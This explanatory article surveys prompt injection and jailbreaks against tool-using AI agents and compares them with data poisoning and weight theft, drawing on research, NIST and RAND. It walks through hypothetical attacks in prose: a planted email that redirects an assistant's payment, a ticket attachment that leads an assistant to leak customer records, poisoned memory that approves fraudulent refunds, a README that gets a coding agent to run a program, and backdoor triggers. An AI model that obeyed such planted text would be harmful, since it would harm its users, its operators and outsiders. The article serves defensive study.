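# Prompt injection and jailbreaks against tool-using AI agents, compared with weight theft and data poisoning

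## How tool-using agents work and what it means to attack one

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can act through other software. While a chatbot only returns text, an agent can search a mailbox, open a web page, run a command or transfer money, then read the result and go on to the next step. Companies now sell agents for programming, customer service, shopping and office work, and much of that work involves reading text written by strangers.

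An agent gets its orders in ordinary language, and the emails, pages and files it works on are also in ordinary language, so anyone who can put text in front of an agent can try to give it orders. The attacker doesn't need a password or a bug in the program code. If the attempt works, the agent carries out the attacker's orders with whatever access it has, which can harm its user, its operator (the business that runs it) or an outsider.

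A prompt attack changes only the model's input and leaves the model itself unchanged. A model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to any input. The developer sets them by training, which means adjusting them repeatedly until the model does well on the training data. That data is a vast collection of text, followed by example tasks and graded answers. After release, the weights normally stay fixed and only the input changes from one use to the next. Other attackers try to steal a copy of the weights or plant examples in the training data.

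### The loop, step by step

A language model can only produce text, so ordinary software carries out every action an agent takes in the world. The loop connects the model to that software.

At each step the software assembles the context, which is everything the model will read: the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools, the user's request, any stored memory, and the results of earlier steps. The model reads the context and produces either a reply to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The software carries out the call and adds the result to the context. The model then runs again on the longer context, and this loop repeats until it produces a reply instead of a tool call. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of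 78 papers, describes the same loop with two optional steps, a lookup in a document store before the model runs and written reasoning before it makes a tool call.

Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, a test of agents on a live machine, put the loop into symbols, and the symbols help to locate the weak point. They write the context at step *t* as

C_t = (C_sys-dev, C_user, C_agent,t, C_env,t)

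The context C_t has four parts: the developer's and operator's rules, the user's request, the record of the agent's own messages and proposed actions, and everything received from the environment (C_env), such as web pages and emails. A function Γ turns the context into the model's input, x_t = Γ(C_t), and the model Π maps that input to an action, u_t = Π(x_t). If the action is a tool call, a gate P takes the context and the call and returns one of three verdicts: allow, review (pause for a human) or block. An allowed call runs, and its result is added to C_env for the next step.

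The weakness is in Γ, which turns the four parts of C_t into x_t, a single sequence of tokens (the word fragments a model reads), even though the parts deserve different amounts of trust. Separators mark where each part begins and ends, but they are also text. Wang and colleagues explain that the model processes the whole context as one sequence, and that untrusted input can imitate trusted input. Developers train models to respect the difference. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to trust system messages most, followed by developer, user and tool messages. But following that order is a learned tendency, and only the gate P can enforce a rule from outside the model.

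### An assistant with a mailbox and a bank account

Suppose Maria has an AI assistant with four tools, which let it search her mail, open an email, send a message and make a payment. She asks it to pay this week's electricity bill and tell her flatmate Tom how much his half is.

At first, the context holds the system prompt, the four tool descriptions and Maria's request. The model calls the search tool with the word "electricity" as its argument. The software runs the search and adds a list of subject lines to the context. The model then requests the most likely email, and the software adds its full text, including an amount and an account number. The model uses those two values in a payment call, and the bank's confirmation comes back as another result. The model then produces a message to Tom. On its last pass, it writes a short reply to Maria, which ends the loop.

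A stranger could send Maria a second email with a subject line close enough to a utility bill's for the search to find it. After some plausible text about charges, the stranger addresses any software that handles the mail, claiming that Maria has already approved a new payee account and asking for her recent bank statements to be sent to an outside address as part of the same routine. Zhao and colleagues built attacks of this type for their email tests, including one technique that fabricates a trail of approvals and another that hides the harmful step as the last item of an ordinary checklist.

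The loop runs as before. The assistant opens the email as part of its job, and the passage enters the context beside Maria's request. If the model follows the passage's instructions, it next outputs a payment call with the stranger's account number. The call is correctly formed and arrives through Maria's session with her permissions. Unless the operator has set the gate to stop payments to unfamiliar payees, the payment goes through. The confirmation enters the context like any other result, and the assistant's final reply may tell Maria only that the bill is paid.

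Having the assistant ignore the contents of emails would not help, because on a normal day the amount and the account number also come from an email. Wang and colleagues call jobs like this context-dependent tasks, in which the agent is allowed to decide what to do based on what it finds. They criticise existing test suites for mostly leaving such tasks out, which makes defences that keep outside content from the model look more effective than they are.

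An email that merely gives a false account number is ordinary invoice fraud, and it might fool Maria too. The request to forward her bank statements is injection in the strict sense, because it gives the assistant a new task unrelated to the one she set, though a competent attacker will combine the two.

### Who attacks whom

Maria's case is an indirect prompt injection. A third party plants instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them against its user's wishes. The user is usually the victim and may never see the planted instructions.

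In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. Maria might try to get the assistant to write a convincing scam message, which the model's developer has trained it to refuse, or to send bulk advertising, which the operator's system prompt forbids. She types the hostile text herself and wants the result. The victims are other people, or the operator whose rules she has bypassed.

Direct prompt injection usually means a user's attempt to override the instructions of the system or the operator, so Maria's bulk advertising is both direct prompt injection and a jailbreak. Some authors use the two terms interchangeably.

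The scheme is even harder to apply in shared channels. Zhao and colleagues placed their agent in group chats on WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, where any participant could mention it and make a request. To the agent's owner, a stranger in the group is a third party, but the software may pass the stranger's message to the model in the slot reserved for users. Zhao and colleagues count such messages as untrusted content whichever slot they arrive in. That seems right, since the slot does not change who sent the message.

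### Where the names came from

The security company Preamble has the earliest dated report of the weakness. According to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), Preamble wrote privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 about injected commands in GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. OpenAI confirmed receipt within half an hour, and Preamble published the correspondence on 22 September.

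On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, told to translate a text into French, instead followed a command inside the text. The programmer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" the next day. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) explains that he based the name on SQL injection, an old attack on databases. A careless program builds a database command by inserting a visitor's input directly into its own code, so if a visitor types code instead of a name, the database runs it. Sending the command and the data separately reliably prevents this. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but wrote in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with their architecture at the time.

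In all these early cases, the attacker typed directly into the application. When a recruitment firm released a Twitter bot that answered posts about remote work, strangers got it to threaten the president. The bot could only write tweets, so attackers could do little more than embarrass the firm.

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker could steer a model while someone else was using it, by planting text in material the application fetched. This had become possible because applications had begun to fetch web pages and call other services. They called the attack indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on their own test applications and on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant. Research has since moved toward indirect injection. Wang and colleagues collected 37 attack papers up to October 2025 and counted 17 on direct injection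 and 20 on indirect, with the indirect ones making up most of the work on agents.

### Three vocabularies

Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", came to regret how loosely people used it. In *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, Willison (2024) says that prompt injection requires an application that joins a developer's trusted prompt to untrusted text, while jailbreaking attacks the model's safety training. By this definition, a user who overrides a translation app's instructions is performing prompt injection, even though no third party's text is involved.

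One of his reasons for insisting was that the most common harm from a jailbreak was an embarrassing screenshot, whereas an injected assistant could give away somebody's password-reset emails. That comparison is now dated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts the model at the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability, which means that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. A user who jailbreaks such a model could gain access to those capabilities.

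Another of his reasons has held up better. A filter trained on jailbreaks learns to detect requests that are plainly harmful. An instruction to find the latest sales figures and forward them to a certain address doesn't look harmful, and it would be normal office work if it came from the right person, so only its origin makes it an attack. He also complained that confusing injection with jailbreaking leads people who want models without safety filters to dismiss injection as a dispute about censorship.

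Willison concedes that prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap a lot, because many products keep their safety rules in the system prompt, so an attack that overrides the prompt also breaks the rules. Others have also found the distinction hard to settle. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* describes how its author treated jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection until an online exchange that included Goodside, Willison and Greshake changed his mind.

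OpenAI classifies attacks by whose authority the attacker tries to take over. Its system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, has a separate heading for jailbreaks, which it describes as prompts that get around the model's trained refusals. The prompt injection heading covers "direct" attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-priority system or developer instructions, and "indirect" attacks, in which third-party content leads the agent to act beyond what the user asked for.

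*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by Gray Swan AI (which runs attack competitions), the UK AI Security Institute and others, uses "prompt injection" most broadly. It is often called the Agent Red Teaming paper, after the benchmark it introduced. It counts all 1.8 million entries to its competition as prompt injections, whether they came through the chat window or through planted data. Many researchers would use "jailbreak" for the attack in one scenario, where the operator tells a shopping agent that its user is 14 and the contestant, playing that user, tries to make the agent buy a gun.

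| What the attacker does | Willison | OpenAI | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* |
|---|---|---|---|
| User gets round refusals trained into the model | Jailbreaking | Jailbreak | Direct prompt injection |
| User overrides the operator's written instructions | Prompt injection | Direct prompt injection | Direct prompt injection |
| Third party plants instructions in content | Prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection |

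Studies differ in what they count as injection, so readers comparing published figures need to check which attacks each study includes. In the Gray Swan competition, direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect attacks in 27.1%, so the combined figure of 12.7% doesn't represent either type. Wang and colleagues use the term more broadly, with a category of "supply-chain" injection that includes poisoned training data, an attack that does alter the model's weights.

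### What counts as a success, and out of how many

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. Zhao and colleagues define success as A × M, where A is 1 if the planted content affected what the agent did and M is 1 if the attacker's goal came about. If Maria's assistant starts the fraudulent payment and the gate blocks it, M is 0 and the attack has failed. If the assistant pays a wrong account because of an unrelated error, A is 0 and the payment doesn't count as a successful attack.

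The denominator of the attack success rate causes more confusion. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports about 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or roughly 3.4%. Its published average of 12.7% is higher because it divides by user sessions, and one session could include many attempts. OpenAI often reports a defender success rate instead. In its tests with repeated jailbreak attempts, the model passes a test of *n* attempts only if it withstands all of them.

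The number of attempts an attacker can make matters a great deal. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At *p* = 1%, a single attempt nearly always fails, but at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds about 63% of the time, which is why Willison calls 99% a failing grade in application security. Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. An attacker who learns from each failure will succeed more often than it predicts, and one who keeps sending the same text to a model that reliably doesn't act on it will succeed less often.

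An attack success rate describes results in a test, even when it is reported with the attacker's budget. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) says that the percentages for an earlier OpenAI model count successful attempts in the company's test environments and do not give the probability of a breach in real use. For Maria, that probability also depends on how many hostile emails reach her inbox and how much her assistant can pay out before it has to ask her.

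## How prompt attacks, weight theft and data poisoning differ

An agent's actions depend on its context and its weights, and the weights depend on the training data. Prompt attacks tamper with the context, data poisoning tampers with the training data, and weight theft copies the weights.

### The comparison in symbols

In the formula u_t = Π(x_t), the symbol Π stood for the model as a whole. To compare the three attacks, the weights need a symbol of their own:

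u_t = Π_θ(Γ(C_t)), where θ = Train(D)

The weights are θ (theta), and Π_θ is the model running on them. D is the training data, and Train is the developer's procedure for turning D into θ. As before, C_t is the context at step *t*, Γ joins its parts into the model's input, and u_t is the action the model then takes.

An interaction-level attacker changes the model's context from C_t to C_t′, which contains some of the attacker's text, and the model then computes Π_θ(Γ(C_t′)). In the notation of Zhao and colleagues, a jailbreaker writes C_user, the user's request, and an indirect injector writes part of C_env, the material from outside. The model's weights θ stay the same, so the text stops affecting the model once it is no longer in the context.

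A poisoner changes D to D′. The developer unknowingly trains on D′ and gets θ′ = Train(D′), and the agent then runs on θ′ for every user and context. The poisoner usually controls only a small part of D and has no control over Train, so they can influence the weights but can't choose their exact values. The poisoned model also has to pass the developer's tests, so many poisoners aim for a backdoor, where Π_θ′ behaves like Π_θ on almost every context and differs only when a trigger, such as a rare phrase, is present.

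A thief copies the weights θ but changes nothing in the company's agent, which still computes Π_θ(Γ(C_t)) as before. The thief can then run the model Π_θ on any input on their own machines, without anyone monitoring it and without the gate P that checks an agent's tool calls. They can also train the copy further, for example to remove its refusals.

Security engineers classify damage by the property an attack breaks. Integrity means a system does what its owner intends, confidentiality means secrets stay secret, and availability means the system works when its users need it.

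| | Interaction-level attack | Data poisoning | Weight theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Part of C | Part of D | A copy of θ |
| Attacker's position | The agent's user, or anyone whose text it reads | Anyone whose text or feedback the developer trains on | Intruder, insider or supplier |
| Access needed | A chat window, or an email, web page or file | A page, dataset entry or rating that ends up in training | A way into the systems that store the weights |
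| Moment in the model's life | In use | Before or during training, with effects in use | Any time after weights exist |
| Property broken | Integrity of the agent's actions, and often confidentiality of the data it can read | Integrity of the model | Confidentiality of the weights |
| Persistence | As long as the text stays in the context or in a store that feeds it | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model | Permanent |
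| Who is harmed | User, operator or outsiders | Users and operators wherever the trigger appears | The developer, then anyone the thief uses the model against |
| How people notice | Strange tool calls in the logs, complaints | Odd behaviour, if someone happens on the trigger | Traces of a break-in, large outgoing transfers, or a copy in circulation |
| Repair | Remove the text, undo the action, tighten the gate | Find the bad data and retrain | Close the breach; nobody can recall the copy |

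Repairing a poisoned model is harder than the table may suggest. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, warns that poisoned examples may be very difficult to find in a large collection of training text. It also cites experiments in which backdoors survived further training, including training meant to make the model safe, so developers can't count on such training to remove a suspected backdoor.

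Backdoors can also belong in two columns, because the attacker may have to alter D to plant the behaviour and C to supply the trigger. In their chapter on predictive AI (systems that classify or forecast), Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and later inputs. With language models, the attacker can sometimes skip the second step by choosing a trigger that ordinary users will type anyway, such as a company's name.

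### One goal by three routes

Suppose a furniture retailer runs a customer-service assistant on a model rented from an AI developer. The assistant can look up orders in the customer database, read customers' messages and attachments, and send email. An attacker wants the names, addresses and order histories of other customers.

The attacker using prompt injection opens a support ticket and attaches a document containing a passage that presents exporting recent customer records as a normal part of handling the complaint. When the assistant opens the attachment, the passage enters C_env. If the model follows the passage, it calls the database tool, receives the records as a tool result and emails them to the attacker. The attack can take minutes and requires only a ticket.

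Vassilev and colleagues list similar attacks that researchers have described or demonstrated. In one, a mail assistant forwards messages to the attacker's inbox. In another, the model puts private data into a web address on the attacker's server and then requests that address, which sends the data to the attacker. Even without improving the model, the retailer could prevent much of the damage by letting the assistant see only the records of the customer it is serving.

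A poisoner has to start much earlier. They need examples in D that teach the model to respond to a rare phrase by sending whatever records it can reach to a certain address. Some publishers of training datasets distribute lists of web addresses instead of the pages, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. The developer then has to collect the altered pages, its filters have to miss them, and the model has to learn the association during training. The retailer also has to choose that model and connect it to its database.

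After all these steps, the attacker sends a ticket containing the phrase. The ticket doesn't need an instruction that a prompt injection filter would recognise, because the model learned the harmful behaviour in training. The poisoned model's tool calls still go through gate P, like any others. This is a slow and unreliable way to rob a single retailer, but the same phrase might work at every company that gives the model similar access. If the retailer itself trains the model further on old support tickets, the attacker can poison it much more directly, because anyone can file a ticket.

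The thief breaks into the developer's servers and steals θ, which gives them a capable model but no customer records. Those records are in the retailer's database and reach the model only as tool results, in C_env, while it is handling a request. The thief's copy has no connection to that database.

The weights may, however, contain some customer records if the retailer has trained its own version of the model on them. Vassilev and colleagues report that language models sometimes complete a passage about a person with email addresses, phone numbers or locations memorised from training data. A thief with the retailer's version could try to extract such details, but would get only what the model had memorised and nothing added to the database after training.

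Weight theft makes a later prompt injection easier. With θ, the thief can compute Π_θ(Γ(C′)) for many candidate contexts C′ and keep one that produces the leak. They can also search for effective text automatically using gradients, which show how small changes in the input shift the output. Unlike attempts on the live assistant, these tests leave no traces in its logs. They don't fully reproduce the live assistant, because the thief doesn't have the retailer's system prompt or the rules in its gate. The thief still has to get the text into the real assistant's context, so the leak itself happens by prompt injection.

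### How the NIST taxonomy sorts the attacks

For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the stage of the model's life at which they happen and by the attacker's objective, capabilities and knowledge. Their four capabilities correspond closely to the symbols above:

- Training data control is power over part of D.
- Query access is the ability to send the model input, which for an agent means writing C_user.
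- Resource control is power over documents or web pages that the model reads while in use, and so over part of C_env.
- Model control is the ability to change θ directly, for example through a developer's fine-tuning service (which lets customers train a model further) or because the weights are public.

An attacker with model control can poison a model without touching the victim's training data. Vassilev and colleagues call this model poisoning. A supplier publishes a ready-made model with a backdoor in its weights, and other companies build products on it. The retailer in the example could inspect every ticket and training example it owned and find nothing wrong.

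The objectives are availability breakdown, integrity violation, privacy compromise and misuse enablement (getting around the owner's restrictions on the model's use). One technique can serve several objectives. An indirect injection can make the model do a long, pointless task before it answers, which hurts availability. It can also make the model misreport a source, which violates integrity, or send off private data, which compromises privacy. The table above therefore lists the security property that each attack typically breaks, but individual attacks may break others.

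Vassilev and colleagues add another set of terms to those of Willison and OpenAI. They use "direct prompting attack" for any attack that the system's main user makes through its input. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack that gets around restrictions on the model's output, and a direct prompt injection is one that exploits how the system joins the user's text to more trusted instructions. An attack can be both, which avoids disputes over how to classify it.

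The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues has no separate entry for a break-in that copies a model's weights. It covers attacks that exploit the way models learn from data, and leaves attacks on the surrounding platforms to conventional cybersecurity taxonomies. It does include model extraction, in which an attacker learns about the weights or architecture by sending queries, and files it under privacy, the word the field tends to use for confidentiality. The division makes sense, since breaking into a server works in much the same way whether it stores weights or payroll files. But a company that used the taxonomy as its complete list of threats to an AI model would miss the most direct way to steal one, which is to break in and copy the weights.

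### RAND's analysis of weight theft

RAND, a US nonprofit research organisation, analysed weight theft in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It concentrated on weights because they contain the results of nearly everything a developer has paid for. It cited published estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model at the time would have cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. To run it, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which they might be able to infer from the structure of the weights.

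RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry, AI companies and elsewhere, and combined their views with published evidence to list 38 attack vectors, or ways of gaining access to the weights, in nine categories. Any security team would recognize most of them, including unpatched software, stolen passwords, forgotten backup copies, compromised suppliers, bribery and extortion. The most extreme are armed break-ins and military takeover. The category specific to AI has five vectors: existing flaws in machine-learning software, deliberate sabotage of that software's supply chain, prompts that lead to code execution, model extraction and model distillation.

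The experts also estimated how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Eight vectors were probably infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two stronger ones. Money spent defending against one category of attack doesn't make up for neglecting another, since a developer with excellent software security can still lose its weights to an engineer who takes a bribe.

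RAND derived five security levels (SL1 to SL5) from these estimates. Each level is defined by the attackers it should stop and includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access controls, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
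| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted software interfaces to the weights, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Limiting the speed of outgoing data can work against weight theft because a leading model's weights take up terabytes, while a normal answer is a few pages of text. But the experts disagreed about whether such limits would stop a thief and whether legitimate work could continue under them.

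In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The upper levels are therefore best read as informed judgements about what protection would be enough. Successful thefts are also hard to count, because most campaigns by advanced groups go on for years before anyone discovers them.

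RAND left out training data poisoning and covered prompt injection only where it leads to code execution. In one of its examples, an attacker used prompt injection on MathGPT, a service that had GPT-3 turn users' questions into Python code and then ran the code. The attacker gained access to the application's environment variables, which are settings that can include secret keys. An agent that can run commands inside an AI developer's own network could give an attacker a similar first step towards stealing the weights. Stolen weights can also help an attacker prepare a prompt attack.

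Because of these exclusions, a security level describes only how well a developer guards its weights, not how the model responds to hostile text. Such text could still make the furniture retailer's assistant email customer records to a stranger, even if the assistant ran on a model protected at SL5.

RAND's follow-up also covers only confidentiality. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) rename the 2024 levels "weight security levels" and add five "insight security levels" for the techniques and know-how used to build models. Many of these insights belong to Train in the notation used here. Drawing on a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 experts, they list 44 ways insights can get out, including conference talks and casual conversation. Stolen weights give the thief "immediate, deployable capability", they write, while a stolen training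 method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided they have the computers, data and engineers to use it. A company could reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights only at level 2.

According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force is developing a technical roadmap and standard for SL5, the top security level for model weights. Its more than 50 participants include decision-makers at AI labs, chip providers and data centre operators.

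### Borderline cases

We can sort most attacks by whether they change or copy the model's weights, θ. An attack that does neither is an interaction-level attack, whatever it is usually called. This rule is useful because researchers use the word "poisoning" for several attacks that don't alter the training data.

Poisoned memory is one of them. Many agents save notes from one session and load them in later ones. An attacker who gets a false or hostile note into that store can influence the agent weeks later, in an unrelated conversation. The effect lasts almost as long as that of poisoned training data, but θ doesn't change. The note works by entering C each time the agent loads it, and the operator can end the attack by deleting it.

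Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, makes the same distinction by a different method. Chu sorted 116 papers partly by whether an attack takes effect within one run of the model, within one session or across several sessions. A fourth class covers attacks whose payload (the planted content that does the harm) sits in the weights or training data, and attacks with no distinct payload. Poisoned memory therefore falls into the several-session class and poisoned training data into the fourth. Chu reports that no surveyed benchmark tests either of these two classes. That claim is doubtful for the fourth class, since Chu also describes BackdoorLLM, a benchmark covering eight backdoor strategies. The gap is serious for memory, because a test that resets the agent after every task can't detect a note that takes effect in the next session.

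The same logic applies to poisoned retrieval documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the context. An attacker who can add a document to the collection can influence the answers to chosen questions. Vassilev and colleagues call this knowledge base poisoning and classify it as indirect prompt injection, which is consistent with the θ rule. The classification fits less well when the document contains a false statement but no instruction, like the email that only gave Maria's assistant a false account number. A defence that looks for planted commands would miss such a document.

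"Tool poisoning" is an interaction-level attack rather than data poisoning, because its malicious instructions are text in C. Many agents now get their tool descriptions from outside servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for discovering and calling tools. Chu describes a malicious server that hides instructions in its tool descriptions and uses them to extract sensitive data. If the tool's program code is malicious and steals data when it runs, the attack is ordinary malware and needs neither C nor θ.

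The rule fails for imitation of a model through its API, the interface customers' software uses to query it. An attacker sends many queries, collects the answers and trains another model on them. The new model has its own weights, θ̂ (theta-hat), and the attacker wants Π_θ̂ to answer much as Π_θ does. Imitation would count as an interaction-level attack under the rule, because nobody has changed or copied θ. But the developer's model still works as intended for everyone else, and the developer has lost some of the advantage it paid for.

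RAND lists this technique, which it calls model distillation, among the ways to steal weights. It separately lists trying to calculate the original weights from a model's answers, which the experts rated anywhere from very easy to obviously infeasible. Grouping imitation with theft seems right, because both do the same kind of harm and the developer can't undo it by deleting text. The expanded rule is then whether an attack changes θ, or gives the attacker θ or a working substitute for it. However, a substitute is less useful than the original for rehearsing prompt attacks, since text that works on Π_θ̂ may fail on Π_θ.

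A hostile web page that an agent reads is an attempted prompt injection, but the same text can also enter the training data D if a developer later collects the page for its next model. It may have no effect there, because text written to command a model in use won't necessarily change what a model learns in training. If it does change the new model's behavior, deleting the page won't undo the change.

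## The routes by which hostile text reaches an agent

An attacker who leaves the weights alone has to get text into the agent's context, which comes from many sources. The table lists these sources for a single agent. Most of this text technically arrives as tool results, because the software calls a tool to fetch an email or a page, but the table uses the tool results row for data from other services, such as a calendar or a customer database. Agents that connect to outside tools or to each other also read tool descriptions and messages from other agents.

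| Entry point | Who can write there | Does the user see it? | Does it last beyond one session? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's turn | The user, and the author of anything the user pastes | Yes, though people paste text they haven't read | Only if the software saves it |
| Web pages | Site owners, advertisers, commenters | Rarely | Yes, for each new visit until someone changes the page |
| Email and chat | Anyone with the address, or any member of the channel | Often only after the agent has read it | Yes, while the message stays there |
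| Documents | Authors and editors | The visible text only | Yes, while the file is in use |
| Code repositories and configuration files | Maintainers, contributors, authors of borrowed code | Seldom in full | Yes, and some files load in every session |
| Installed skills | The publisher, or anyone who can alter an update | At installation, if they look | Yes, until someone removes the skill |
| Tool results | The service's operator, its users, intruders | Usually only in logs | Only if the service returns the same data again |
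| Images and screens | Whoever supplies the picture, page or app on display | The picture, but perhaps not what is hidden in it | Yes, while it stays on display |
| Retrieval stores | Anyone who can add or edit a document | At most as a cited source | Yes, until someone removes the document |
| Long-term memory | The agent, drawing on anything it has read | Only if they inspect the memory | Yes |

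### Reading what strangers write

*SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) summarises AI companies' published guidance on how much authority each channel should have. Under this guidance, web pages, tool outputs, uploaded files, automatically saved memories and text quoted inside a user's message have no authority. If a user pastes a stranger's email into the chat, the model should treat the email as information, even though it arrived in the user's message. The companies differ on some other channels.

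An attacker can reach an agent through a web page without ever having used the agent or dealt with its user, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) point out in *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections, or about one per 100,000 addresses. That average is a poor guide to the risk to a particular agent, because an agent opens the pages its task leads to, and an attacker can write a page to turn up in searches for a certain product or error message.

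Attackers can also hide text from people while leaving it readable to software. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains an invisible instruction to approve them for interview. Willison describes a demonstration in which the security company PromptArmor put its instructions on a web page in one-pixel type.

Some hostile images contain no readable text, so a filter that searches for suspicious wording would miss them. Chu cites an experiment in which imperceptible changes to less than 5% of a web page's pixels steered agents that browse by looking at the screen, with a 67% success rate.

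Coding agents routinely read files written by other people. In a scenario from Dehghantanha and Homayoun, a user asks a coding assistant to find a popular Python project and set it up. The project's README, which explains how to install it, contains a note instructing AI systems to download and run a program. The assistant can run commands and was already going to follow the README's installation steps.

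Attacks planted in skills are harder to defend against. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that a user installs to teach an agent a procedure. A model can't treat a skill as just information, because the user installed it for its instructions. In *ClawGuard*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models without added defences. The models withstood at least 92.78% of attacks planted in web and local content, but on average only 56.67% of attacks planted in skills. The comparison is rough because each channel had its own test suite. Two of the web suites also date from 2024, so developers have had time to train models against similar attacks. Still, a gap in this direction would be expected if models have learned not to follow instructions in web pages but are meant to follow those in skills.

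### Text that comes back later

Anyone who can add a document to a retrieval store can use it to get hostile text to the agent. In a company that may be every employee, and if the store copies from a public wiki, it may be anybody. The search software ranks passages by how well they match the question, regardless of whether the source is trustworthy. Chu cites an experiment called PoisonedRAG, in which as few as five planted documents in a collection of over 10,000 corrupted the targeted answers more than 90% of the time.

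Attackers usually can't write to an agent's long-term memory themselves, so they have to get the agent to do it. Chu illustrates this with an invented customer-support agent. A customer attaches a PDF receipt containing an instruction, in microscopic type, to remember that a certain user's refunds above $500 should be approved without checks. The agent saves the instruction with its summary of the case and sends a normal reply. Six weeks later, the software loads the saved instruction while the agent handles another ticket, and the agent approves a fraudulent refund of $2,000. Both sessions look routine in the logs.

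An attack through the agent's memory succeeds only if the agent saves the hostile text, the software loads it in a suitable later session, and the model acts on it. The chance of success is the product of the three probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it, but published tests often cover only some of these steps. Chu reports that MINJA, an attack by someone who can only send the agent queries, succeeded at the first step 98.2% of the time, putting malicious records into the agent's memory. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) instead starts each test with a contaminated memory, so it omits the first step.

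*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) collects 284 attacks from 98 sources and records each attack's entry point separately from its trigger. Of the 34 attacks on memory and retrieval stores, 31 take effect when the agent retrieves or recalls the planted text, so watching the agent's behaviour in the session when the text was planted would reveal little. These counts cover attacks that researchers have written about and don't measure how common the attacks are in practice.

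### Exits

Hostile text can cause harm outside the agent only once the agent acts on it or releases an answer. The defence paper *APEX* (2026) calls this point the execution boundary.

Outgoing messages are the simplest way for data to leave. An agent with an email tool can forward private mail to the attacker. It can also send scam messages to the user's friends from the user's account. Web requests are easier to overlook, and through them even an assistant that cannot send email can leak a mailbox. The agent can put the data in the address of a page it requests, as in the retailer example. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, adds that loading an image or offering the user a link to click can also leak data.

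Purchases and payments move money directly. Changes to files can destroy work or create a new entry point, for example when an agent alters a configuration file that it will load in its next session. Commands allow the widest range of actions, including sending data, changing files and installing software. Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite a study that found 19 flaws across 11 agent frameworks through which attackers could run their own code. Some attackers may only want to waste the victim's money by keeping the agent busy with paid services.

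To do serious damage, an attacker needs a way to get text into the agent, a way to get data or actions out of it, and something valuable that the agent can reach. If an agent reads public news pages and can only write summaries, a hostile page can make the summary wrong, but there are no secrets to steal and no account to spend from. An agent that can read payroll data and send email is a more valuable target, but an outsider can't exploit it by injection if it reads only text written by trusted staff. In a jailbreak, the hostile text comes in through the user's own message, the only output may be the reply, and the target is often what the model knows how to do.

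### The confused deputy

Security engineers called this kind of problem a "confused deputy" long before language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler on a computer that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the system's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it, even though the user had no permission to access that file. The compiler is the deputy, a program with its own authority that acts on someone else's request.

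Maria's assistant is in the same position. The stranger can't pay money out of her account, but the assistant can, and the stranger supplies the number of the account to be paid. The bank sees a valid login. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions someone has authorised, and that security teams have to check who an agent is acting for.

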